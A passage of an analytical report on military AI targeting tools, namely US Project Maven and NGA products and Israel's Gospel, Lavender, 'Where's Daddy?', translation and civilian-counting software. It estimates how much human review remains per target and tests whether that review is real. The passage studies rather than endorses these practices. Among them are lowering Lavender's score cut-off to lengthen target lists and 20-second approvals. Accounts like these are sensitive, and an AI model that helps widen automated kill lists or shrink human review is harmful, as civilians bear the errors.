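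The number of users has grown quickly too. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. For May 2025, CSIS reports more than 20,000 users of MSS, but Whitworth gave 20,000 as the number using NGA Maven through more than 35 tools, so the growth from 2025 to 2026 is less certain than the growth during 2026.

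Many of these users don't work on targeting. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon was also using MSS for logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budget data. The Marine Corps, which had about 5,500 users in one month that summer, opened the system to all its commands in October. The user total includes supply officers who check how many missiles are left as well as analysts who confirm targets, so it doesn't show how many analysts use the system or how many it has replaced.

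### Intelligence products without a human author

NGA issues some intelligence products that no analyst has worked on. In June 2025 Whitworth said the agency had started putting a standard border around them with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, he wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know that such a product "has not been touched by human hands", so that they could ask further questions about it.

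The border also appears to be used on products for which people did some of the work. It includes a table showing whether software analysed the image or only distributed the result, so an analyst's own findings might have the border because software sent them out. NGA would not release the template, and Breaking Defense does not report how many products have the border or how many of those are entirely automatic.

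It is also unclear whether any of them proposed a target. Whitworth named targeting, warnings of attack and the safety of navigation as areas in which a person may need to check a model's work. A count of vehicles at a base seems a more likely subject, since CSIS describes counting vehicles or people in an image as a task that software can largely do alone.

A product like that could still end up in a target folder. A colleague who doubted an analyst's count of lorries at the warehouse could call the analyst and ask how clear the image was. If software produced the count, nobody may have looked at the image, and the colleague would have to find and examine it.

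### Whether analysts have lost their posts

There is no clear public case of an American military service or intelligence agency cutting analysts' posts because of AI. They have announced retraining instead. Novelly (2026), in *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline*, reports that NGA is making AI and data management part of its core expectations for staff and changing how it trains new and existing employees. *The Army's New Intel Playbook* (2025) describes similarly rapid changes in the work of army intelligence soldiers.

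Whitworth told the same audience in June 2025 that NGA was "not fearful about whether it replaces people's jobs" and that experienced analysts would be needed to coach the models. As the agency's director, he has an obvious reason to reassure its staff, but NGA's results so far are consistent with what he said, because it has used the software to produce more. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sorted through 40 per cent more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision. NGA also used automation to produce 7,500 maps of Latin America in about eight weeks, a job that Whitworth said would previously have taken seven and a half years.

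The Army has cut staff posts, but AI has not been shown to be the reason. The U.S. Army's *Letter to the Force* announced the elimination of 1,000 positions at its headquarters as part of an effort to fill combat units. The letter also promises to put AI into command posts to speed up decisions, but it does not connect this to the cuts. The 18th Airborne Corps' cell of about 20 people does not prove that anyone lost a post either, because the corps built it for exercises.

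Cuts may also happen without an announcement. Pierson describes a generational transition among imagery analysts, and anxiety about what their role will be if machines detect things first. An agency could reduce the number of analysts by not replacing those who retire.

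## Which tasks Israel's target-generation systems took over

Yossi Sariel, who championed Israel's AI systems, wanted machines from the start to help find targets and to speed up their approval, a broader aim than Project Maven began with.

### Sariel and the "human bottleneck"

Sariel took command of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit that kept Israel's target bank, in February 2021. During a sabbatical at an American military university, he had written *The Human-Machine Team* (Y.S., 2021), a book about AI published under his initials. In it, he described people as a "bottleneck" in targeting. He wrote that thousands of investigators would need years to prepare 80,000 targets before a war, and that within weeks or months the army would no longer know which were still relevant. Once the war began, no number of people could produce enough new ones. He imagined a team of people and machines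 that could prepare the 80,000 in advance and then add 1,500 a day.

Sariel saw the bottleneck in both finding targets and "decision-making to approve the targets". A person can stop a strike at the approval stage, so speeding up that stage could weaken the check. He wrote that people and machines would make "mutual decisions" and that the team would help monitor ethical issues.

The Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald says Sariel expected AI to replace 80 per cent of foreign-language analysts within five years. His book makes the weaker forecast that machines could take over more than 80 per cent of the tasks of analysts who listen to and translate intercepted speech, and says intelligence organisations would still need these analysts. An agency could then keep all its linguists and have them do more of the remaining work, or keep one in five. Sariel did expect this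 job and that of analysts who study aerial images to almost disappear by 2040.

The book also explains how to build a "targets machine". Engineers collect as much varied data as they can, organise it so that software can process it, and train a model on targets the army already knows about. They test the model on new data, adjust it and have it suggest further targets. These suggestions, which Y.S. calls predictions, mostly concern the present. In his example, the machine uses what the army knows about Hezbollah to suggest where else in Lebanon the group might have hidden rocket launchers.

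### Gospel: proposing sites

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other sites as targets. It searches a database known in the military as "the pool", which Unit 8200 and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, built after communication failures in the 2006 war in Lebanon. Sariel's book gives an example of a question that pooled data can answer: who spoke to someone in Iran, lives within 100 metres of a suspicious place, was driving north in the past hour and did not sleep at home last night? Without the pool, an analyst would have had to piece the answer together from several separate collections.

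According to the Post, the process works like this:

1. Drones, F-35 aircraft, satellites, underground seismic sensors and intercepted communications supply the data.
2. Hundreds of purpose-built algorithms search it for signs of military activity. One looks in satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried a rocket.
3. Gospel brings the algorithms' estimates together and gives the coordinates of a possible tunnel, rocket or other target.
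4. An analyst examines the suggestion. If it passes, a senior officer puts it in the target bank.

A former military officer told the Post that the image-searching tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes.

Like Maven, Gospel took over the search and the first decision about what to examine more closely. An analyst searching manually for a buried rocket had to pick a field, compare years of pictures and notice a small change.

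Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, for its 2023 investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’* that Gospel also automatically recommended attacks on houses where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad lived. Fabric over a hole is evidence about the field itself, but a house is listed because of who lives there, and even a perfect photograph of the house may not show an analyst whether the man inside is a militant.

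Senior commanders also lost some information about where a target came from. An analyst could open a Gospel suggestion and see the intelligence behind it, but the reports commanders received did not distinguish algorithms' findings from people's. One former official doubted that even the person preparing the report always knew the difference. NGA's border around machine-generated products is meant to prevent this confusion.

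### Lavender: scoring people

In earlier wars, the Israeli army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Abraham (2024) describes the work this required in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine based on interviews with six intelligence officers. An officer had to cross-check evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, get his address and contact details, and find out when he was at home. Staff could do this by hand because the list had only a few dozen names.

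After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of the group's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. But according to a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., the army had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were.

Lavender supplied the names. In the officers' account, it worked in four steps:

1. Engineers gave the software data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad.
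2. The software learned which characteristics those people had in common.
3. It looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.
4. Officers chose a cut-off, and people who scored above it became potential targets.

The Post reported that a person's score could rise if he shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed his address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. The examples in Sariel's book also include new phones, new addresses and sharing a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah militant.

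Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described either Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology. The software uses positive-unlabelled learning, which means it learns from examples of confirmed militants and from unlabelled people, some of whom may be militants the army has not identified. The lack of confirmed civilians in the data makes it harder to measure how often the software mistakes a civilian for a militant.

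The war probably made some of the signs less reliable. On 13 October the army ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, so a change of address was no longer unusual. One of Abraham's sources said Palestinians changed phones all the time during the war. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A model trained on their communications would tend to pick out other people who communicate like civilian officials.

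The cut-off turns the scores into a list. Suppose that software scores the 1,000 adults in an invented neighbourhood, 50 of whom are militants:

| Cut-off score | People on the list | Militants on it | Others on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 80 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 70 | 80 | 36 | 44 |
| 60 | 200 | 48 | 152 |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 makes the list eight times as long without any new intelligence. The longer list has four times as many militants and 44 times as many other people. In practice, the officer who chooses the cut-off sees only the length of the list, because the numbers of militants and other people stay unknown until someone investigates each person.

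B. told Abraham that on days without enough high-scoring targets, the army lowered the threshold for attack. He said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, about 1.6 per cent of Gaza's population, and that the number changed all the time. The peak was higher than Israel's own estimate of Hamas's membership, which +972 Magazine put at about 30,000. Members of Islamic Jihad may account for some of the difference. But B. also said that when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began marking police officers and civil defence workers.

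Lavender took over the work of identifying junior militants. If the officers are right, it also took over most of the judgment, because they had to treat its output as an order and did not have to examine the intelligence behind it. An officer who moves the cut-off adds or removes thousands of people without learning anything about any of them, whereas an analyst could once have left one man off the list because the evidence against him was doubtful.

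But analysts had never done most of this work. Identifying tens of thousands of junior militants by hand would have taken far more staff than the army had, so the shortage of analysts had limited how many people it could bomb in their homes. Commanders chose to widen the list, and Lavender made that practical. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, similarly argued in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* that the technology is a problem, but people decide how to use it.

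### "Where's Daddy?": reporting when someone is home

Besides a name and a score, the air force needed a location for each target. According to Abraham's sources, surveillance systems automatically linked each person to a family house. Officers then entered names into tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", which followed thousands of people at once. When a tracked person arrived home, the program alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing.

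The tracking programs replaced staff who had to work out when people were at home, one person at a time. Someone watching a house might also have noticed children coming back from a neighbour's, but an alert about one man's arrival would not include that.

People still decided whom to track, but some of them were quite junior. One source said he once added about 1,200 people to those being tracked, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. In hindsight, he thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level.

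Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army used a tool for this job, but did not confirm the details of how it worked. According to press reports, it relied on the location of mobile phones, which people lend, lose and give away. B. said that if a militant had given his phone to his son or brother, the army would bomb that person instead.

A soldier told the Post that the army also obtained live photographs of people inside their homes and compared them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. This could reveal that the wrong man had the phone, but it could not show that the right man was still active in Hamas, which worried some of the soldiers.

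### Software that listens and translates

*From Traffic Analysis to Artificial Intelligence*, an article three Unit 8200 officers (G., G. and L.) wrote for the military's website, describes how the unit automated language work. It explains that audio linguists used to listen to intercepted calls, text analysts read written messages, and translators handled the most difficult material. These specialists were the first to see the raw intelligence and picked out what was relevant.

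The unit now uses software to transcribe calls, extract text from images, and translate the results into Hebrew. An analyst who knows no Arabic can then search thousands of conversations for a name or a place. Reading a translation is also much faster than listening to a recording. The unit's staff spent thousands of hours labelling examples to train the software.

The officers write that they are "gradually replacing human functions" in the search for information, but that they do not want to replace their people. They can do both if linguists move to other work, and the article says some became language experts who train the software and help where it falls short. Still, some jobs seem to have gone. The National Interest's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection* says military intelligence was starting to give up some of its human translators, and the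 Post reported that Unit 8200 cut Arabic specialists when it reorganised.

G. and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect transcript leaves out intonation and cultural background. A linguist might hear that a man who threatened to blow something up was joking with his cousin, while an analyst reading the Hebrew would see only the threat. The software's transcripts were also flawed. Two former military leaders told the Post that an internal audit found some of the Arabic systems failed to interpret important slang. An analyst who could not understand the original would have trouble catching such a mistake.

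### Software that counts civilians

Two people told the Post that software used in the Gaza war estimated how many civilians were in an area by analysing drone footage and counting the smartphones connected to mobile phone towers.

Israeli officers showed journalists one such system in October 2023. It divided a map of Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each according to how many residents had left. Officers said the map helped them decide what the army could do in an area and which weapons it could use.

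The exact formula is not public, but a simple version shows how the estimate could go wrong. Suppose a block had 1,000 residents and 400 active phones before the war. If 40 phones are still active, the software would estimate that 100 people remain. But if half the phones still in the block have run out of power, about 200 people actually remain. Human Rights Watch warned of this kind of error because Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza and bombing had badly damaged the phone network.

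Human Rights Watch also found data for the 620 blocks in the source code of the army's evacuation website, where the military had apparently published it by mistake. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army used the data for.

Counting by hand was slow. According to +972 Magazine, when the army planned to destroy a high-rise in earlier operations, staff phoned the residents, fired warning missiles and checked drone footage to see that people were leaving. This took two to three hours per building.

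Once the expected civilian deaths have been estimated, someone still has to judge whether the military gain justifies them. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army set a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. With a limit like that, an officer only has to check whether the estimate falls within it. Commanders set the limit, so here a general rule replaced case-by-case judgment, and the software made the rule quick to apply. The army denies working this way and says its procedures require an individual assessment for every strike.

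The table sets out what each kind of software took over.

| Software | Task it took over | What people still did | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel | Searching for sites and proposing them | Examined suggestions and added them to the target bank | Army statements and anonymous officers |
| Lavender | Identifying suspected militants | Set the cut-off and made a brief check, according to the officers | Anonymous officers and a lecture; disputed by the army |
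| "Where's Daddy?" | Watching for someone to come home | Entered the names and marked the house | Anonymous officers; Human Rights Watch confirmed its function |
| Language software | Transcribing and translating | Trained the software and handled difficult material | Article by three officers of Unit 8200 |
| Civilian-counting software | Estimating how many people were present | Compared the estimate with a limit | Anonymous sources and a demonstration to journalists |

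### What the reported totals count

On 2 November 2023 the army announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza, according to the Post. Gospel may not have found all of them, because the army started the war with an existing bank of targets and turned to Gospel when the bank ran low. In the announcement, as quoted by +972 Magazine, the army said the system produces targets quickly and also improves existing intelligence, so some of the 12,000 may be older targets that Gospel only updated.

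The figure of 37,000 for Lavender is the number of people the system marked, not the number the army attacked or killed. Four of Abraham's six sources gave a similar figure, and the army denied that such a kill list existed.

### The army's account and the reliability of the reporting

In IDF (2024), an explanation published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, Israel's military describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says that being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. It also says that Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research. The analyst has to examine the basis of each suggestion independently, an authorised officer has to approve the result, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The army says these tools "do not replace the intelligence analyst".

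The army had earlier told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database", in a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). That description does not rule out a scoring system, because a database can store a score beside each name, and a user can then make a list by sorting the names by score and choosing a cut-off.

The head of data science at the army's Unit 8200, identified only as Colonel Yoav, also described such a system in a private lecture, footage of which +972 Magazine obtained. He said it found "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He added that the army had used the tool in Gaza in May 2021 and that people made the final decisions. The lecture is strong evidence that the unit had a scoring tool, but it does not prove that the tool was Lavender.

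The dispute over how the army used Lavender is harder to settle. The army cites its written procedures, while Abraham's sources describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. The accounts could differ because officers ignored the procedures or commanders relaxed them. But the sources say the army gave them sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. For any given strike, that contradicts the army's statement that an analyst had to examine every target independently.

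Almost all the evidence for the officers' side comes from anonymous sources. Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission, so they had good reason to hide their names, but outsiders cannot check who they were or what they saw. The Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people, also reported that Lavender scored people, though some of the Post's sources may have spoken to +972 Magazine too. The officers differed in their views of the system. B., who gave some of the most damaging details, defended it, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

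Abraham writes that the army developed Lavender for the war that began in 2023, while the Post dates it to 2020. The army may have adapted an older tool.

### Lebanon and Iran

Much less is known about Israel's use of AI for targeting in Lebanon and Iran. The best account is Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, a March 2026 interview with Colonel Rotem Bashi. He commands Matzpen, the unit that builds the Israeli military's command software. Bashi said that AI tools helped build attack plans and assess the damage afterwards, but that AI "does not replace people entirely".

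Other Israeli systems take over later stages of targeting than Gospel and Lavender do. Loham connects the target bank with the available aircraft, munitions and fuel so that planners can organise waves of strikes. The air force first used it in the 2025 war with Iran and now relies on it for planning. Another system coordinates the timing of operations, which staff used to arrange by phone, and a third helps to draft orders. Planners are less likely to ask each other why a target is on the list when it appears on a shared screen than when they spoke by phone.

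Ynetnews also reported that target production had "expanded dramatically" and that the recent pace was more than 15,000 targets in 15 days. It is unclear whether that figure includes American strikes.

The interview does not mention Gospel or Lavender, and the army's explanation discusses them only in connection with Gaza. Unit 8200 also kept a bank of Hezbollah targets, and Sariel's book used Lebanon as its main example, so the army probably has similar tools there. But there is no public evidence that it has scored people in Lebanon or Iran as it reportedly did in Gaza.

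## Calculating how much human work remains for each target

Staff time per target is the total working time of everyone involved, divided by the number of targets they handle:

staff time per target = (number of staff × hours each person works) ÷ targets handled

Suppose 100 analysts each work eight hours a day and together handle 100 targets a day. Each target then gets eight hours of work. If software lets ten analysts do the same job, the time per target falls to 48 minutes. The same happens if all 100 stay and handle 1,000 targets a day.

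| Arrangement | Staff | Targets a day | Staff time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 100 | 8 hours |
| Fewer people, same output | 10 | 100 | 48 minutes |
| Same people, more output | 100 | 1,000 | 48 minutes |

Cutting the staff reduces the number of people who know about the strikes and could object. Raising the output instead keeps all 100 people in their jobs, but fewer of them may know about any one target. Eight analysts once spent an hour each on the suspected rocket warehouse, but one analyst might now handle it alone in 48 minutes. An assessor therefore needs to know how many people work on each target as well as how much time they spend on it.

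Published figures rarely fit the formula. The number of targets handled should include those that staff reject, because rejecting a target also takes time. But armies usually announce only strikes or the number of targets a machine produced. Many figures also measure speed instead of hours worked. A request that sits in an inbox for 12 hours takes almost no staff time while it waits, so an army can answer it far faster without saving any labour.

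### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known figure is a ratio of 100 to 1, which comes from Probasco's report that about 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war. In 2026, CSIS called it the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but CSIS was quoting Probasco, so the figure still has only one source.

The 20 people worked in exercises, which start with simple simulations and build up to units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. Many of the interviewees had helped create the system. The comparison is supposed to hold performance constant, but Probasco does not say whether performance means the number of targets, the time taken or the share of targets that were correct.

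The headcounts do not cover comparable groups either, since the 2,000 is roughly the staff of the whole air operations centre. The 25-person team inside that centre was 1.25 times the size of the new cell, but that ratio is probably too low because the team relied on people elsewhere.

The new cell also relied on at least 21 software companies, and possibly as many as 70, to help develop the system. They worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing and correcting, and once improved an algorithm after soldiers noticed that it did worse in different weather. If each of 21 companies had five people on the project, the count would rise from 20 to 125, and the ratio would be 16 to 1 even against the full 2,000.

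In the podcast *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026), Steve Feldstein, who studies military technology at the Carnegie Endowment, says that a model needs dedicated staff to supply labelled images suited to the place where an army will use it. A calculation of labour should include these staff, though few of them would know enough about a particular strike to object to it.

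Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on Maven and has since retired, has described a classified study that found a smaller saving, with one-tenth of the manpower doing the same work. Outsiders cannot check which tasks the study covered or what it held constant. O'Callaghan is also an interested party. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, calls him one of the system's key architects. Still, a tenfold saving is easier to believe than a hundredfold one, and it would let the army remove nine people in ten if it kept its output the same.

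The corps's result has become a benchmark for other work. CSET researchers suggest that similar software could make comparable improvements in supplying artillery with ammunition and planning daily air missions, with fewer people and no loss of human judgment. These projections are not evidence that the original ratio was right.

### Gains in speed

The officer who described accepting Maven's labels in rapid succession also told Manson that it was possible to sign off as many as 80 targets an hour with the system and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. These figures are one person's estimate and don't include how many of the 80 were mistakes. But they compare the same person doing the same job, so they are more useful than the ratio of 100 to 1, and they put the gain at only 2.7-fold. They also suggest that human sign-off could be very quick even before AI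 was involved.

An unnamed NGA official quoted in Manson's book reported much larger gains. According to CSIS, the official credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase, for a total that would be 50-fold. It is unclear which steps the official was timing, or whether the number of staff and the standard of review stayed the same.

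Manson has also given daily totals that may come from the same claim. GZERO Media (2026) reports her saying that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. If the number of people reviewing targets stayed the same, each target would get a fifth of the review time. But not every processed target is necessarily struck. The highest number of targets reported struck in one day of the Iran war is just over 1,000, and Manson said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that this "doesn't have to be because of AI".

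CSIS describes those first-day strikes as ten times what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day. That looks low, because in 2003 American and allied aircraft hit roughly 19,900 aiming points in 30 days, or about 660 a day, without such a system. One target can have several aiming points, but targets would have to average more than six each to bring the 2003 rate down to 100 targets a day.

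### Israel's 50 targets a year

Aviv Kohavi, who had just retired as head of Israel's military, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine generated 100 a day once the army activated it. The Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald quotes the figures. At that rate, the machine would generate 36,500 targets a year, 730 times the old output.

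Kohavi did not claim that the machine had kept up this pace for a year. The 11-day war of 2021 was Israel's first chance to use the new tools. A Unit 8200 commander said in a talk that the army used data science to hit 450 targets in that war, or about 41 a day. Kohavi's two figures may also count different things. The 50 were targets for the target bank, which had to be validated, while the 100 may include suggestions that nobody had yet reviewed.

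The reported cut in image searching from a week to 30 minutes would make that task 80 times faster, assuming a 40-hour week. If searching had taken up half the work on each target, output would not quite double, because the other half would take as long as before. Even if searching had been the whole job, output would rise only 80-fold, so faster searching alone cannot explain a 730-fold increase. The rest would have to come from automating other tasks, adding staff, or doing less work on each target.

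There is some evidence that the army did less work on each target in the 2023 war. It had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a suggestion from Lavender, but two people told the Post that it reduced this to one at the start of the war. A lower standard lets the same staff produce more targets with the same software. Kohavi, a strong supporter of the AI tools, gave no staff numbers for either period, so we cannot calculate from his figures how much human work remained.

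### Experiments that compare AI with human planners

The US Air Force has run more careful comparisons in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Military crews work through invented combat problems with and without planning tools built by software developers. After the first experiment, in 2025, the Air Force said AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

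DASH-2, held that summer, tested how well the tools could choose a weapon system for a target that someone had already identified. Six companies and a military team watched crews do the job by hand and had two weeks to build tools to help. In the final runs, the organisers compared people using the tools with people working without them.

Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. That makes the AI about 400 times faster per plan. But Claude said that not all of the AI's plans would work. It made subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, which a person would need expertise and time to find. If someone spent two minutes checking each of the ten plans, the AI's advantage would shrink from 400-fold to less than threefold.

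Officials nevertheless described the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Both statements could be true if the human crews made as many mistakes. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) adds that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of the tool's recommendations that were valid from 70 per cent in testing to more than 90 per cent.

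Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take 100 hours. In practice, a crew would look at only a few solutions for each problem, and the software would probably choose them.

DASH-3, in September 2025, gave the clearest result in AI's favour. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain planned whole courses of action, such as carrying out an airstrike or protecting a disabled navy ship. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. Henley reports for the Air Force, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that AI tools took less than a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable.

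These numbers compare the best tool with typical human performance in conditions that were hard for people. The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that people and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing material, but people often forgot or misremembered it. A crew using its own equipment on problems it had trained for would probably have done better.

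The best tool's developers had also standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form the software could use before timing began. A calculation of staff time should include that work, spread over all the plans the tool produces. In a long campaign it might add only seconds to each plan, but if the data kept changing, somebody would have to keep preparing it.

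Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, said that none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use. He also said that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force could carry out. If all 13 steps took the same amount of work, fully automating one would save less than 8 per cent of the work. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions", which people then had to finish.

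In the latest experiment, a crew of Air Force and Space Force personnel did baseline runs and then runs with the companies' tools, and software measured each run. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or accuracy figures for either set of runs.

The published results of the DASH experiments are good evidence that software can draft plans much faster than people, and sometimes better. They are weak evidence about review, because the organisers told the crews in DASH-2 what the target was, so the crews did not have to decide whether it was military or civilian.

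### A thousand decisions an hour

Army leaders hope that units using Maven will be able to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, according to Probasco. Twenty people have 72,000 seconds of working time between them in an hour, so each decision would get 72 seconds if one person handled it and nobody did anything else. If two people had to examine every target, each would have 36 seconds per target. A single officer approving all 1,000 would have 3.6 seconds for each.

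The pace is less extreme than it first appears, because the decisions include dismissing targets as well as choosing them. If staff dismissed 900 of the 1,000 targets, the approving officer would have 36 seconds for each of the remaining 100. But the staff would still have only 72 seconds per target, on average, to decide which 900 to dismiss.

A force could restore the time people spend on each target by adding staff or by slowing down. At the hoped-for rate of 1,000 decisions an hour, it would need about 167 lawyers working at once to give each target ten minutes with a lawyer. Few campaigns would need that pace for long, because in 13 hours a staff would make 13,000 decisions, one for each target American forces struck in 38 days of war with Iran.

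### Israel's target centre and the trouble with averages

The same calculation gives a very different result for Israel's target centre. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed it around the clock in the early days of the 2023 war. If each worked an eight-hour shift, they put in 2,400 hours a day. At Kohavi's rate of 100 targets a day, that is 24 hours of work for each target, far more than a perfunctory approval would take.

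But Kohavi gave that rate before the 2023 war, and the army struck much faster during the war. By 2 November it said Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or about 450 a day. Adam Raz, an Israeli historian who interviewed soldiers and commanders, calculated that the army hit about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. The table uses the same 2,400 hours for each number of targets.

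| Source of the rate | Targets a day | Staff time per target |
|---|---|---|
| Kohavi's figure for the machine's output | 100 | 24 hours |
| Army's total by 2 November 2023 | About 450 | A little over 5 hours |
| Raz's peak rate, if it lasted all day | 2,880 | 50 minutes |

None of these rates measures exactly what the centre handled. The strike counts include targets already in the bank and leave out suggestions the centre's analysts examined and rejected.

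Even an accurate average could hide very short reviews. The Post reported that vetting a suggestion from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. If 90 out of 100 targets got three minutes each and the other ten got five hours each, the average would be about 33 minutes. An average of hours is therefore compatible with one officer's statement to Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions.

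The 2,400 hours also include the work of everyone at the centre, and only some of them vetted targets. Others may have maintained software or prepared data. If a target got 24 hours of work and 23 went to finding it and measuring its position, one hour was left for considering whether to strike it. Dividing the hours by the targets gives the same result whether 24 people spent an hour each on a target or one analyst spent three working days on it.

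A more useful measure would be the median time each reviewer spent on a nomination, calculated separately for each kind of target and including rejections. Targeting software could record when someone opens a nomination and when they accept or reject it. Those records would still overstate the attention some targets received, since a nomination can stay open while the analyst is on the phone about another one.

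## Testing whether the remaining human review is real

An analyst with an hour to review a target can still approve it without looking at the evidence. The time available limits how good a review can be, but an assessor needs other signs to tell whether analysts are using that time to review.

### What to look for

A review is real if it would stop a bad nomination. Five questions help to find out whether it would:

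1. How long does the reviewer spend on each decision? A few seconds are enough to see that the software has labelled a cow as a lorry, but not to find out what a lorry is carrying.
2. What share of nominations do reviewers reject? If they reject almost none, either the nominations are excellent or the review is a formality.
3. Does the reviewer see the evidence? An officer who receives only an address and a score has nothing to check them against.
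4. Does the reviewer know that a machine produced the nomination? Software makes different mistakes from a colleague, so the reviewer needs to know which kind to look for.
5. What happens to someone who says no? People will reject fewer nominations if each rejection brings a reprimand or an hour of paperwork.

The rejection rate is most useful alongside an independent estimate of how many nominations are wrong. Suppose an audit finds that 10 per cent are wrong, but reviewers reject only 1 per cent. Even if every rejection is correct, they catch only a tenth of the mistakes. A high rejection rate is less conclusive, because reviewers might be rejecting good nominations and approving bad ones.

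An army could also measure this directly by adding nominations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with fake X-ray images of weapons. The army would have to remove its fakes before anyone acted on them.

### Review in Gaza

B., the senior Israeli officer who defended Lavender, told Abraham he spent about 20 seconds on each person the software had marked. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He used the time to check that the target was a man, for example by listening to the target's voice. Officers believed Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women in their military wings, so they assumed a woman on the list was a mistake.

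This check would catch the mistake if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son, his brother or another man. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones passed to other men. If he is right, even a careful officer could not have caught most of them with this check.

B. said he handled dozens of names a day. At 20 seconds each, even 100 would have taken him only 33 minutes, so a lack of time does not fully explain why his checks were so short. He said officers had checked more thoroughly at first but stopped doing so once the system seemed right most of the time. Another source told Abraham that a junior militant was not worth the manpower.

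Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 names at its peak. Reviewing each for 20 seconds would take one person about 206 hours (37,000 × 20 ÷ 3,600), or five weeks of work. The roughly 300 soldiers at Israel's target centre could have finished in 41 minutes, or in about 15 days of eight-hour shifts if they had spent an hour on each name. Some of them had other work, so the review would have taken longer, but the army could still have spent more time on each name if it had been willing to attack more slowly.

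Other reviews took from three minutes to five hours, according to the Washington Post investigation in the NZ Herald. This doesn't necessarily contradict B., since units may have followed different rules, and the rules changed during the war.

The army also weakened the review by requiring one human source instead of two to confirm a Lavender suggestion. If a source wrongly confirmed one in five false suggestions, two independent sources would both confirm only one in 25, so dropping the second source would let through five times as many mistakes. One person told the Post that halving the work was acceptable in a war, but "they sometimes cut all the work". A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the army's Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's suggestions. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male,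 which supports B.'s account.

The reports senior commanders received did not show which findings came from algorithms and which came from people, so commanders could not weigh them differently. An internal audit had found that one language-processing tool was less accurate than a human officer would have been, but a commander who read the audit still could not tell which of the day's findings came from that tool.

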